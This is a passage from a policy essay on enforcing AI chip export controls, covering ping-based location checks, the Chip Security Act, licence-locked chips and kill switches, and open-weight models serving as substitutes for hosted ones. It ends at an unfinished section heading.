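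Location checks therefore help with one part of Refusal, which is noticing diverted chips in time to withhold more. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after their first export. Suppose a front company orders 1,000 chips a month for a year and sends them all to China. If the seller finds out after two months, it can hold back the other 10,000, but if it finds out from an inspection at the end of the year, all 12,000 will already have been delivered.

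A holder that finds a chip in the wrong place must also be willing to withhold what the chip needs. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that location checks make sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that it may stop caring. Washington has since approved large sales of the H200 but still bars the more advanced Blackwell chips, so it still has export restrictions to enforce.

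### How a ping limits the distance

The method with the most support among researchers is ping-based location verification, also called delay-based verification, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, made an early case for it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* acknowledges that the method is much less precise than GPS but argues that it is precise enough for export controls and harder to falsify.

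A check has five steps:

1. *The operator sets up landmark servers.* These are trusted computers at known places.
2. *A landmark sends a challenge.* It sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. *The chip signs a reply.* It uses a private key stored inside it, as in attestation, so the reply identifies the individual chip.
4. *The landmark stops the clock.* It also checks the signature.
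5. *The operator works out the greatest possible distance.* If that distance excludes every forbidden country, the chip passes.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from the server to the chip and back, it has travelled at most about 2,000 km, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. A cautious operator would instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, which nothing can exceed and which raises the limit to about 1,500 km.

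For example, suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, and the landmark is in Singapore. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a signal would need at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back, or about 26 through fibre. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hong Kong.

A fast reply can show that a chip hasn't been smuggled, but a slow reply is much less informative. Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delays, so a reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Hong Kong or from a badly connected building in Johor, and it doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the chip.

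The operator needs landmark servers close to the data centres it checks, especially near a border. To place a chip within 100 to 150 km, it needs a reply within one millisecond. According to Transformer, IAPS estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is at most about 3% of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027. The estimate covers the servers but not the staff who would follow up the alerts.

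### Chips that do not answer

A chip without power or a network connection cannot answer a ping. *Near-Term Verification Methods* notes that delay-based checks therefore reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored, and much of the known smuggling happens before any legitimate buyer installs the chips. Tracking devices can help monitor this stage. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put them in selected shipments of advanced chips, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). However, these devices track shipments rather than individual chips, and the authorities used them only where they already saw a high risk.

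Ping-based checks can't distinguish chips still in their boxes from smuggled chips that nobody has connected, because neither would respond. This limitation matters in the dispute over Megaspeed, whose chips often sat in boxes. A seller could require chips to respond within a set number of weeks after delivery, and refuse to send more until they do.

A chip can also go silent for many innocent reasons. Suppose a system covers a million exported chips, and on a given day 1% of them are in transit, switched off or under repair. Investigators would then have 10,000 silent chips to ask about, far too many to visit, so they would have to look for patterns, such as a whole shipment that never came online.

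### The CSET study

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the available methods in September 2026. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen require a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They considered five categories:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
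- geolocation, which includes GPS, pings, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. The other methods fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips inspections and pings would each detect per dollar. Inspections did not outperform pings in any of them. This is strong evidence that the result does not depend on one convenient set of assumptions. But all the scenarios come from the same model, so they all omit whatever the model leaves out.

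Unlike a ping, an inspector can go into the building and find out why a chip isn't responding. CSET therefore recommends using pings widely, with a small number of inspections to follow up suspicious results. *Near-Term Verification Methods* proposes a similar combination, with video inspections as another option when ping results look odd.

CSET concludes that location checks would, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also says that the checks have significant shortcomings, which limit their net value and have received too little attention. Smugglers would spend money trying to defeat the checks, and the expense might discourage some of them, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

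Some of CSET's recommendations are meant to reduce these problems. A chip may pass through several owners, and each could fail to report that it has moved. CSET therefore recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where every chip should be and reporting any that are elsewhere. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, because a company that sells chips would have a conflict of interest: it might lose a customer each time it reported a missing chip.

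### The Chip Security Act

Congress has considered requiring such checks since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a matching House bill. The original bill would have required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists export certificates, regular contact with a server and software that authenticates the chip as possible mechanisms.

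On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) notes that the indictment in the Supermicro case a week earlier had made the effort more urgent.

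The revised version gave the Commerce Department more time and more choice. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares its deadlines with those of the original:

| Measure | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Companies must report chips that fail a check | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
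| Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | It "shall" | It "may", up to two years after the assessment |

If the committee's text became law in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027, and any stronger one might not arrive until the end of 2030. Both would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so they would do little about chips already in China.

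The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. The act doesn't explicitly require every chip to answer pings, and the Commerce Department decides which methods are sufficient. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspecting facilities, having companies attest to where their chips are, and pings, the strictest option.

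How much the act achieves could depend on this discretion. CSET also favours letting companies choose at first, but only among methods that meet its four criteria. If the department accepted a company's own word or an inventory tool, it would rely on evidence that CSET considers too insecure. The department would then have to tighten the rules later, as CSET recommends once companies have tested their methods.

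The reporting duty is stricter than the one in the original bill. Companies would have to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. They would therefore have to report a chip that doesn't respond even if nobody had evidence of smuggling.

In July 2026 Senate leaders were preparing to add the act and two other bills on China to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chair, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the sponsors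 needed to attach the bills.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 5 December. Leaders had not released the final defence package, which both chambers and the president still had to approve. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this is one of the most reliable ways to get the act passed. But a late change is possible. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove another chip measure from that year's defence bill. The final text may also differ from the committee's. Faisal describes the current version as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which would still let the department choose the method.

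### Whether the industry can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, has opposed the act from early on. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full review of their technical feasibility first. In March 2026 it called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia's engineers seem to have thought otherwise. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, Newsroom America reports. Foster has an interest in presenting his bill as practical, so his account alone would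 be weak evidence.

Engineers have already demonstrated ping-based location checks on Nvidia's H100, using servers rented from Google. James Petrie, a specialist in computing security at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's own documentation, the chips already contain the necessary key. Changing a chip's design usually takes two to three years, but a software-only method could be ready much sooner, in as little as six months by one IAPS estimate. IAPS had earlier found software-only checks feasible and relatively cheap.

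Nvidia also has its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025. Customers use it to prove the identity and location of their chips, and BIS uses the records in its audits. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's interview with House lawmakers, Nvidia announced that it would make the software mandatory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. As part of the same programme, Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites after shipment, and it has created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

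A company can hardly require its customers to use a tool that does not work, so it is now hard to argue that location checks in general are infeasible. It is still partly fair to call them untested. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, fewer than the 136,000 or more that Megaspeed alone imported. Its users so far have presumably been willing to prove where their chips are, which a smuggler would not be.

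The programme is also Nvidia's own policy, which Nvidia can change. It covers foreign companies that rent out chips, but not every foreign buyer, and other chip designers don't have to copy it. A law would apply to Nvidia's competitors as well. This may partly explain why Nvidia, which had resisted tighter controls, now says it has "confidence in Congress" to set limits on sales to China.

Other critics think the act is too slow and too weak. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the committee's text describes inspections as "periodic" but does not require them to be random or at short notice. This complaint is sound, because a site that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, but the department could fix the problem in its rules without changing the act. Rehman also fears that AI may become dangerous before the deadlines, and wants the department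 to act well before them. The case for speed is stronger now that Nvidia is extending its own software to foreign cloud companies.

### Privacy and trust

Buyers have reason to ask what else a tracking feature might do. In 2025 Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia replied that they contained no "kill switches" or back doors. A ping-based check requires neither, because it only shows how far away a chip could be, which may narrow its location to an area hundreds of kilometres across. The check does not expose the data the chip is processing, and disabling the chip remotely would require a separate feature.

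Some opponents compare the act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s device with a built-in way for the American government to read encrypted messages. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, answers that location checks involve no such access. It adds that companies keep the location data and notify the authorities only when they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The reply about encryption is convincing. The reply about data is less convincing under the committee's text, which requires reports whenever a check fails and allows the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman would require that record because it could later help verify an international treaty. A foreign company might reasonably worry that the record would show another government where its computing power is. An independent body could reduce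 this worry by running the checks and telling BIS only about chips it could not account for.

Another objection is that foreign governments may distrust tracked chips and buy from Huawei instead, in which case the United States would lose both the sales and the control. Few buyers could switch completely today because Huawei's chips are still weaker and much scarcer than Nvidia's, but the risk will grow if that changes. CNAS (2025) recommended a design that buyers may find easier to accept, in which software lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. An honest owner can benefit from the check because it can show a clean record when it applies to buy more chips.

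### A chip in the right place with the wrong user

A location check cannot show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would answer every ping correctly in both cases. The article concludes that location data means little without context and that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. The first conclusion is right about rented chips, but location data can help detect smuggling, which moves chips to places they should not be.

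*Near-Term Verification Methods* recommends separate checks on the customer and on what the customer does. An exporter can search company records for hidden owners before shipping, and can compare the declared use of the chips with the customer's actual business. The ownership search can't be used to monitor the customer after the sale, so the cloud company, which has the accounts and the bills, is best placed to know who is renting its chips.

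The new BIS rule on remote access depends on that knowledge, and Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two bills that would accompany the Chip Security Act, also addresses remote use by Chinese companies. Location checks and rental rules are both needed, because strict rental rules alone may encourage smuggling, as Tang and Tran warned, and strict location checks alone would encourage renting.

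## Chips that need permission to keep working

A location check can show that a chip has gone missing, but the chip keeps working for whoever has it. Some researchers therefore propose chips that stop working, or become very slow, unless their owner keeps supplying new authorisations. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) calls these authorisations operating licences. Others call the method offline licensing, because the chip can check a licence without a network connection.

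A chip is normally supplied once, but one with a licence lock would need a continuous supply of licences to keep working. The controlled resource would be the licence, a short signed file, and whoever has the private key that signs it would control the supply.

### How a licence runs out

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a deliberately simple version that would run in the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. A regulator signs it. The chip then goes through five steps:

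1. *It looks for a licence.* It does this when it starts and whenever the last licence runs out.
2. *It checks the licence.* The signature must match the regulator's public key, the licence must name this chip, and the serial number must be higher than any the chip has used before.
3. *It records the serial number.* This prevents the owner from using the same licence twice.
4. *It adds the budget to a meter and starts work.* The meter counts down with each clock cycle.
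5. *It stops when the meter reaches zero.* It does nothing more until it gets a new licence.

Clock cycles are the ticks that pace a chip's work, so the budget measures running time rather than useful computation. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days.

The sample licence has no expiry date, so an owner could save licences for later. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more only after the chip has attested that it used the earlier ones. Other versions use time limits, which avoid the problem but require a reliable clock on the chip.

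In every version, the chip stops working when it doesn't receive permission to continue. A regulator can't reliably send a stop signal instead, because the owner controls what reaches the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that refusing to renew a chip's licence is the only reliable way to switch it off remotely.

This makes offline licensing a slow way to stop a chip. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, defines a kill switch as a system that lets an organisation rapidly shut down a process it believes is causing harm, like those used in refineries and chemical plants. Offline licensing can't rapidly shut down a chip that has three weeks left on its licence. Shorter licences would help, but Petrie's firmware design records used licences in a small permanent memory, which may have room for only tens or hundreds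 of them. If a chip can record 60 licences and its owner uses it for five years, each licence has to last about a month.

### A training run on monthly licences

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. With 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, the run would take about 116 days at full use. If each licence lasts 30 days, every chip needs one at the start and three renewals. A regulator that refuses the second renewal stops the run on day 60, just over halfway through.

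Chips in a real training run do less useful work than they could at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the same run would take more than nine months and need nine renewals, giving the regulator more chances to refuse. But a developer with 100,000 chips at full speed could finish in under 12 days, before the first renewal. Monthly licences would therefore give a regulator little control over the largest clusters. The regulator would have to issue shorter licences for those clusters, or decide before a run starts whether to allow it.

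Ansari describes a scheme from RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping completely. Ten thousand such chips would do the work of 100 licensed ones, so the four-month run would take about 32 years. The owner could still use the chips for small jobs, such as finding out why the licences had not arrived.

The regulator also has to know when to refuse a licence. It can't tell from a count of cycles whether a chip is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. Petrie suggests that the regulator could ask applicants who they are, where their chips are and what they will use them for, and stop licensing any chips that an inspector finds missing. Location checks would work well with licensing, because they could identify missing chips and the regulator could then withhold their licences.

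*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that automatically disable themselves if they move to a forbidden area or their licence expires. It presents these features as a supplement to export controls, expected to reduce the number of working smuggled chips.

### Rules that several governments agree on

A cycle budget can only switch a chip on or off. Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple propose a more ambitious system, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, in a report commissioned by ARIA, a British research agency. They would add a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could monitor all the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both. If someone broke in, the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside and could also permanently disable the chip.

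The guarantee processor could enforce much narrower rules than a cycle budget. It might require a licence only for training runs above a certain size, or let a model run only on approved chips and with the model's safeguards in place. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules. An owner could also use the system just to prove what a chip had done, or accept a rule for a fixed period without being able to cancel it early.

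*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes keeping the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can design and make them. Rival governments might accept this arrangement more readily than a device built by only one of them.

A chip can't always detect what a computation is for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model looking for software flaws, where the computation may be the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Dalrymple originally imagined chips that would enforce agreed rules by themselves and never report to any authority, so that nobody would need to know who owned them. He and his co-authors now think key parts of this are probably infeasible, at least at first. Besides the problem of detecting intent, everyone would have to trust a new device to be almost flawless, and states might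 see binding rules on their chips as a violation of their sovereignty.

They also use a simple model to ask when states would keep such an agreement. The agreement would probably be stable if a state that cheated had at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, racing carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and winning was worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating at these limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times as much as keeping the agreement, so the two choices are nearly equal. For a government that put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, the figure would be about 1.11, giving it a reason to cheat.

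### Thousands of small off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip so that the lock does not depend on a single component. Each block would control a simple but necessary function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would need its own licence. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

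The main aim is to stop a secret private project with a budget of perhaps $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Stopping a state is more ambitious. Ansari expects that a state with specialised laboratories could defeat the protection on individual chips, but that doing so for thousands would be economically implausible. A state that can interfere with the chips' design or manufacture is more dangerous, because it could put the same weakness in every chip.

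Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is tight once designers add protection against physical attacks. But even blocks ten times larger would use only about 5% of the chip's transistors.

The number of licences could be a bigger problem. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips, with 1,000 blocks on each and two licences per block per day. The authoriser would have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers can sign files that fast, but doing so is harder when several governments have to approve each signature and keep their keys in special secure hardware.

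### A global pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international system, the Compute Pause Button, for halting any training run that exceeds an agreed threshold of computation. It would combine offline licensing and built-in limits on a chip's total operations with a worldwide chip registry, identity checks on buyers, export controls and limits on production. An expert panel would regularly revise the threshold, because better algorithms reduce the computation a given ability requires.

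The system's breadth is an advantage because a registry or an inspection might catch what a chip's lock missed. But the system needs far more agreement between governments than a lock on one company's exports would. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that there is political will for it, and they acknowledge that some mechanisms, particularly those that require new hardware, are not ready.

| Design | Who would hold the signing key | What it is meant to prevent | What exists |
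|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | One regulator or several | Use of stolen or smuggled chips, and unlicensed training | A design; the H100 appears to have the security features it needs |
| FlexHEG | Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states | Misuse, and breaches of agreements between states | A design that could build on existing trusted execution environments |
| Embedded off-switches | Left open; perhaps a regulator or the members of a treaty | Unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips | A design on paper |
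| Compute Pause Button | Would depend on the international agreement | Training above an agreed threshold | A policy framework; some of its parts, such as export controls, are in use |

### How much of this works today

Ansari's survey of April 2026 covers 20 hardware-level ways to govern AI: seven that monitor chips, six that verify claims about them and seven that enforce rules. The ratings show how far enforcement inside the chip lags behind enforcement by companies and governments:

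| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies refuse to serve a customer | Currently deployable |
| Governments restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines | Currently deployable |
| Chips count their own operations | Requires R&D |
| Chips enforce licences | Requires R&D |
| Chips contain off-switches | Requires R&D |
| An authority disables chips remotely | Requires R&D, and politically speculative |
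| Several parties must sign before a training run can start | Speculative |

The methods that still require R&D have no working prototype, but some of their parts exist. The H100 has counters that track its operations, though Nvidia designed them for debugging and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a lock meant to work against an uncooperative owner. Under the name Intel On Demand, Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. This shows that a chip can enforce a licence, but those buyers had chosen the product, so it is little evidence of how well the lock would hold against a smuggler.

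Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in firmware in about three months and a sturdier version in six. He expected it to be simpler than Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, because the chip would not have to detect what kind of work it was doing. But Nvidia's own test driver lifted that limit on some machines, and a firmware lock would depend just as heavily on the chip company never releasing a faulty version. Petrie recommends thorough testing by outsiders, and updates that stop a chip from going back to older firmware.

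The hardware estimates are also old. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading companies could develop the necessary security features in as little as 18 months or as long as four years. If they had started then, the estimated completion date would fall between July 2025 and January 2028.

### A stolen or misused key

Anyone who stole the signing key could issue valid licences for every chip that accepted it. The firmware version stores the regulator's public key in software, so an update could replace it after a theft. The embedded version builds the public key into the circuits so that nobody can change it, and a stolen signing key would therefore keep working for the life of those chips. Petrie would limit the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips.

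Requiring several signatures also makes it much harder for a thief to issue licences. Suppose three governments each have a key, and each key has an independent 2% chance per year of being stolen. If any one signature were enough, the chance that a thief could issue licences would be about 5.9% a year. If two of the three had to sign, it would be about 0.12%. Requiring all three would reduce it to less than one in 100,000, but then any one government could shut down every chip by refusing to sign.

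A key's legitimate holder may also misuse it. A government could withhold licences from political opponents, a foreign company it wanted to damage or an ally it wanted to pressure. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They would require several major states to approve the rules. They also suggest that chips keep working without a licence for a minimum set of permitted uses, which they compare to a bill of rights. This minimum would protect a university running small experiments better than a company that needs a whole data centre. It would also be technically difficult to provide, because its rules would be permanent and nobody could reliably correct a mistake in them later.

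Chip companies could hold the key instead, but Petrie would rather they didn't, because fear of bad publicity might stop them from refusing a customer. They could still deliver the licences from their existing servers. They would also keep partial control over licensing whatever the law said, because they sign the firmware that checks the licences.

### Shutting down the wrong people

A licensing system could also cut off lawful users by accident. If the authoriser's computers fail, an attacker destroys the keys or a cable breaks, new licences stop arriving, and the chips stop working when their current ones run out. If the chips belong to a cloud company, its customers would lose service too.

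Most of the remedies are familiar from other critical systems. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to give engineers time to restore a connection, and backup copies of the keys in several places. In an emergency, a satellite link or a courier with a storage device could deliver the licences. An owner could also keep several unused licences on each chip, but these, like a licence server's longer approvals, would let a barred owner keep using the chips for longer.

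The consequences also depend on which chips have the lock. Nvidia points out that its graphics processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, where a sudden stop could kill people. CNAS would use operating licences mainly for the specialised data-centre chips that export controls already cover. That answers most of the objection, but hospitals and traffic systems increasingly depend on services that run in data centres.

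### Nvidia and China on kill switches

Nvidia stated in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote the post, which seemed to be aimed at American lawmakers. The subject had recently come up because of the Chip Security Act, although the location checks it would require do not disable anything.

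Reber compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for your parking brake. He argues that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers would try to exploit, and would destroy trust in American technology. He says a smartphone's remote wipe is different because the owner chooses to use it.

The part of this argument about secrecy does not apply to a lock that the seller discloses and the buyer accepts. CNAS says operating licences need neither hidden monitoring nor insecure back doors. But Reber is right that a disclosed lock would still be beyond the owner's control and would give attackers a valuable target. Spreading thousands of blocks across a chip removes the single point of failure in the hardware, but the signing key is still a single point of failure unless several parties share it. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose any feature that makes its chips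 less attractive to foreign buyers, though that doesn't make its security argument wrong.

"Kill switch" can also be confusing because people use it for controls on models as well as on chips. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes an American bill from July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their most powerful models, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train. A developer could obey such an order by stopping its own servers, without any lock in the chips.

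A few days before Nvidia's post, China had accused the company of already building the kind of control that Reber said it never would. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, the weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. According to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), the regulator asserted that the chip contained tracking and remote shutdown technology. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors that would let anyone control them remotely. CTV News noted that the United States had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier.

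The accusation may have been partly a bargaining move, but a foreign buyer has no easy way to check a secret design with billions of transistors. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole flexHEG design and let other countries' experts take sample components apart to confirm that they match it. This could show whether a chip has a hidden switch, but it would not reassure a buyer who objects to the disclosed one.

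Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative because of that objection. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities with their governments' consent and can't switch them off remotely. A country that imports chips that depend on an American-held key would give up much more control. Sharing that key among several governments could reduce the country's fears, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

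### Giving buyers a reason to accept a lock

Buyers who dislike locked chips may look for unlocked ones. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by speeding up a rival's innovation, while very lenient ones allow evasion to continue. An unpopular lock could also speed up a rival's innovation, especially as Chinese-made chips improve.

CNAS proposes offering locked chips to customers who would otherwise get none. The US Commerce Department could promise chip companies access to certain foreign markets if they built in an agreed set of security features. The companies would then pay for the research in the hope of future sales. This is probably the most practical route, because it gives everyone some reason to cooperate.

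The offer is weaker than it was in 2024. Washington has since approved large sales of the H200 to China, so the United States would have to offer something better with the lock, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Beijing's reaction to the H20 suggests that it might refuse any chip with an acknowledged off-switch, however powerful. The offer may work better in countries such as Malaysia, where the United States worries about diversion but the local government has not tried to replace American chips.

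### The chips already in use

Even a perfect licence lock on new chips would not affect existing ones. Nobody seems to have published a count of chips without a lock, but an estimate from Epoch AI allows a rough calculation. It puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world's AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents, practically all of which must be unlocked, because there is no working prototype of a licensing chip.

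An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, as in the earlier example. At full use, 22 million of them could complete about 570 training runs of 10^26 operations in a single month. The smuggled chips alone could complete about 17. These figures exaggerate what anyone could do in practice, because the chips belong to many owners and are not connected to one another. Even so, it would be many years before locks on new chips could prevent training runs of that size. The locks could matter sooner for much larger runs that need the newest hardware.

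Ansari cites an estimate of five and a half to eight years for self-metering chips. This is also the most useful estimate for licence locks, because they need a meter too. If companies began in December 2026, locked chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The estimate includes four years for the new chips to spread after development ends.

Four years is reasonable for that stage if the world's stock of computing power keeps growing quickly. If the stock doubles every year and every new chip has a lock, unlocked chips would make up about 6% of the total after four years. If it grew by only 30% a year, they would still make up 35%. In both cases, the number of unlocked chips would fall only as they wore out or their owners retired them. Until the first locked chips went on sale, that number would keep rising, and with yearly doubling it would nearly triple during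 even the shortest development period, 18 months.

A firmware update could be much faster. Petrie thought in 2024 that within about a year it could reach chips already sold, provided they had the right security features. Governments could require owners to install it, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. A large cloud company would probably comply. Smugglers would have little reason to, since they have no warranty and don't depend on lawful suppliers, so the update would mostly miss chips that had already evaded export controls.

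## Open-weight models and copied abilities as substitutes

Someone with smuggled, unlocked chips still needs a model to run on them, but no longer has to steal one. Several developers, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of models that can do much of what the best hosted models do. If a hosted model's developer turns a user away, one of these models may be a substitute, meaning a different resource that does the same job well enough.

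### How a substitute differs from a leak

Unlike a leak, a substitute gives the holder no culprit to look for and no security hole to close, because nobody has taken anything from it. Anthropic still has the weights of Fable 5 and can still cancel any customer's account, but a customer who can do the same work with a downloaded model no longer needs Anthropic's permission. The control fails because the Need is gone, even though Sole supply and Refusal both still hold.

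Publishing a model also spreads an ability further than a secret theft does, but substitutes are easier to predict than thefts. Several organisations measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with hosted ones, so a holder can estimate how many months its refusal will matter.

### When a substitute is good enough

An open-weight model is good enough for a task if it succeeds as often as the user needs, at a price and speed the user can accept, even if other models are better. Its average score across a set of tasks is relevant only to users whose work resembles that set.

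The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing centre, has published results that show how much depends on the task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. Two of its tests compare as follows:

| Task | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | GPT-5.5 (hosted) | Claude Mythos Preview (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|
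| Solve advanced high-school mathematics problems | 97.8% | 98.7% | 95.0% |
| Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 can replace the hosted models on mathematics problems like these without a measurable loss, because the differences in the first row are within the margin of error. It is a much weaker substitute for a company that wants to move an old program to a new language. The second row gives the share of hidden checks that the rewritten program passed, and GLM-5.2's version failed more than half of them. The hosted models' versions would also need repairs, but far fewer.

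When both kinds of model can do a task, the open one is often cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares costs on computer security tasks that both models in a pair always solved. It puts the cost per task at $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Open models can handle a growing range of tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both from the summer of 2026, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) finds that open and closed models can both do jobs that would take a person less than eight hours, but that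 jobs of eight to twelve hours still require a closed model. This finding warrants some caution because Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, and because its analysis relies partly on the length of task that a model completes half the time, a success rate too low for much paid work.

### How many months behind

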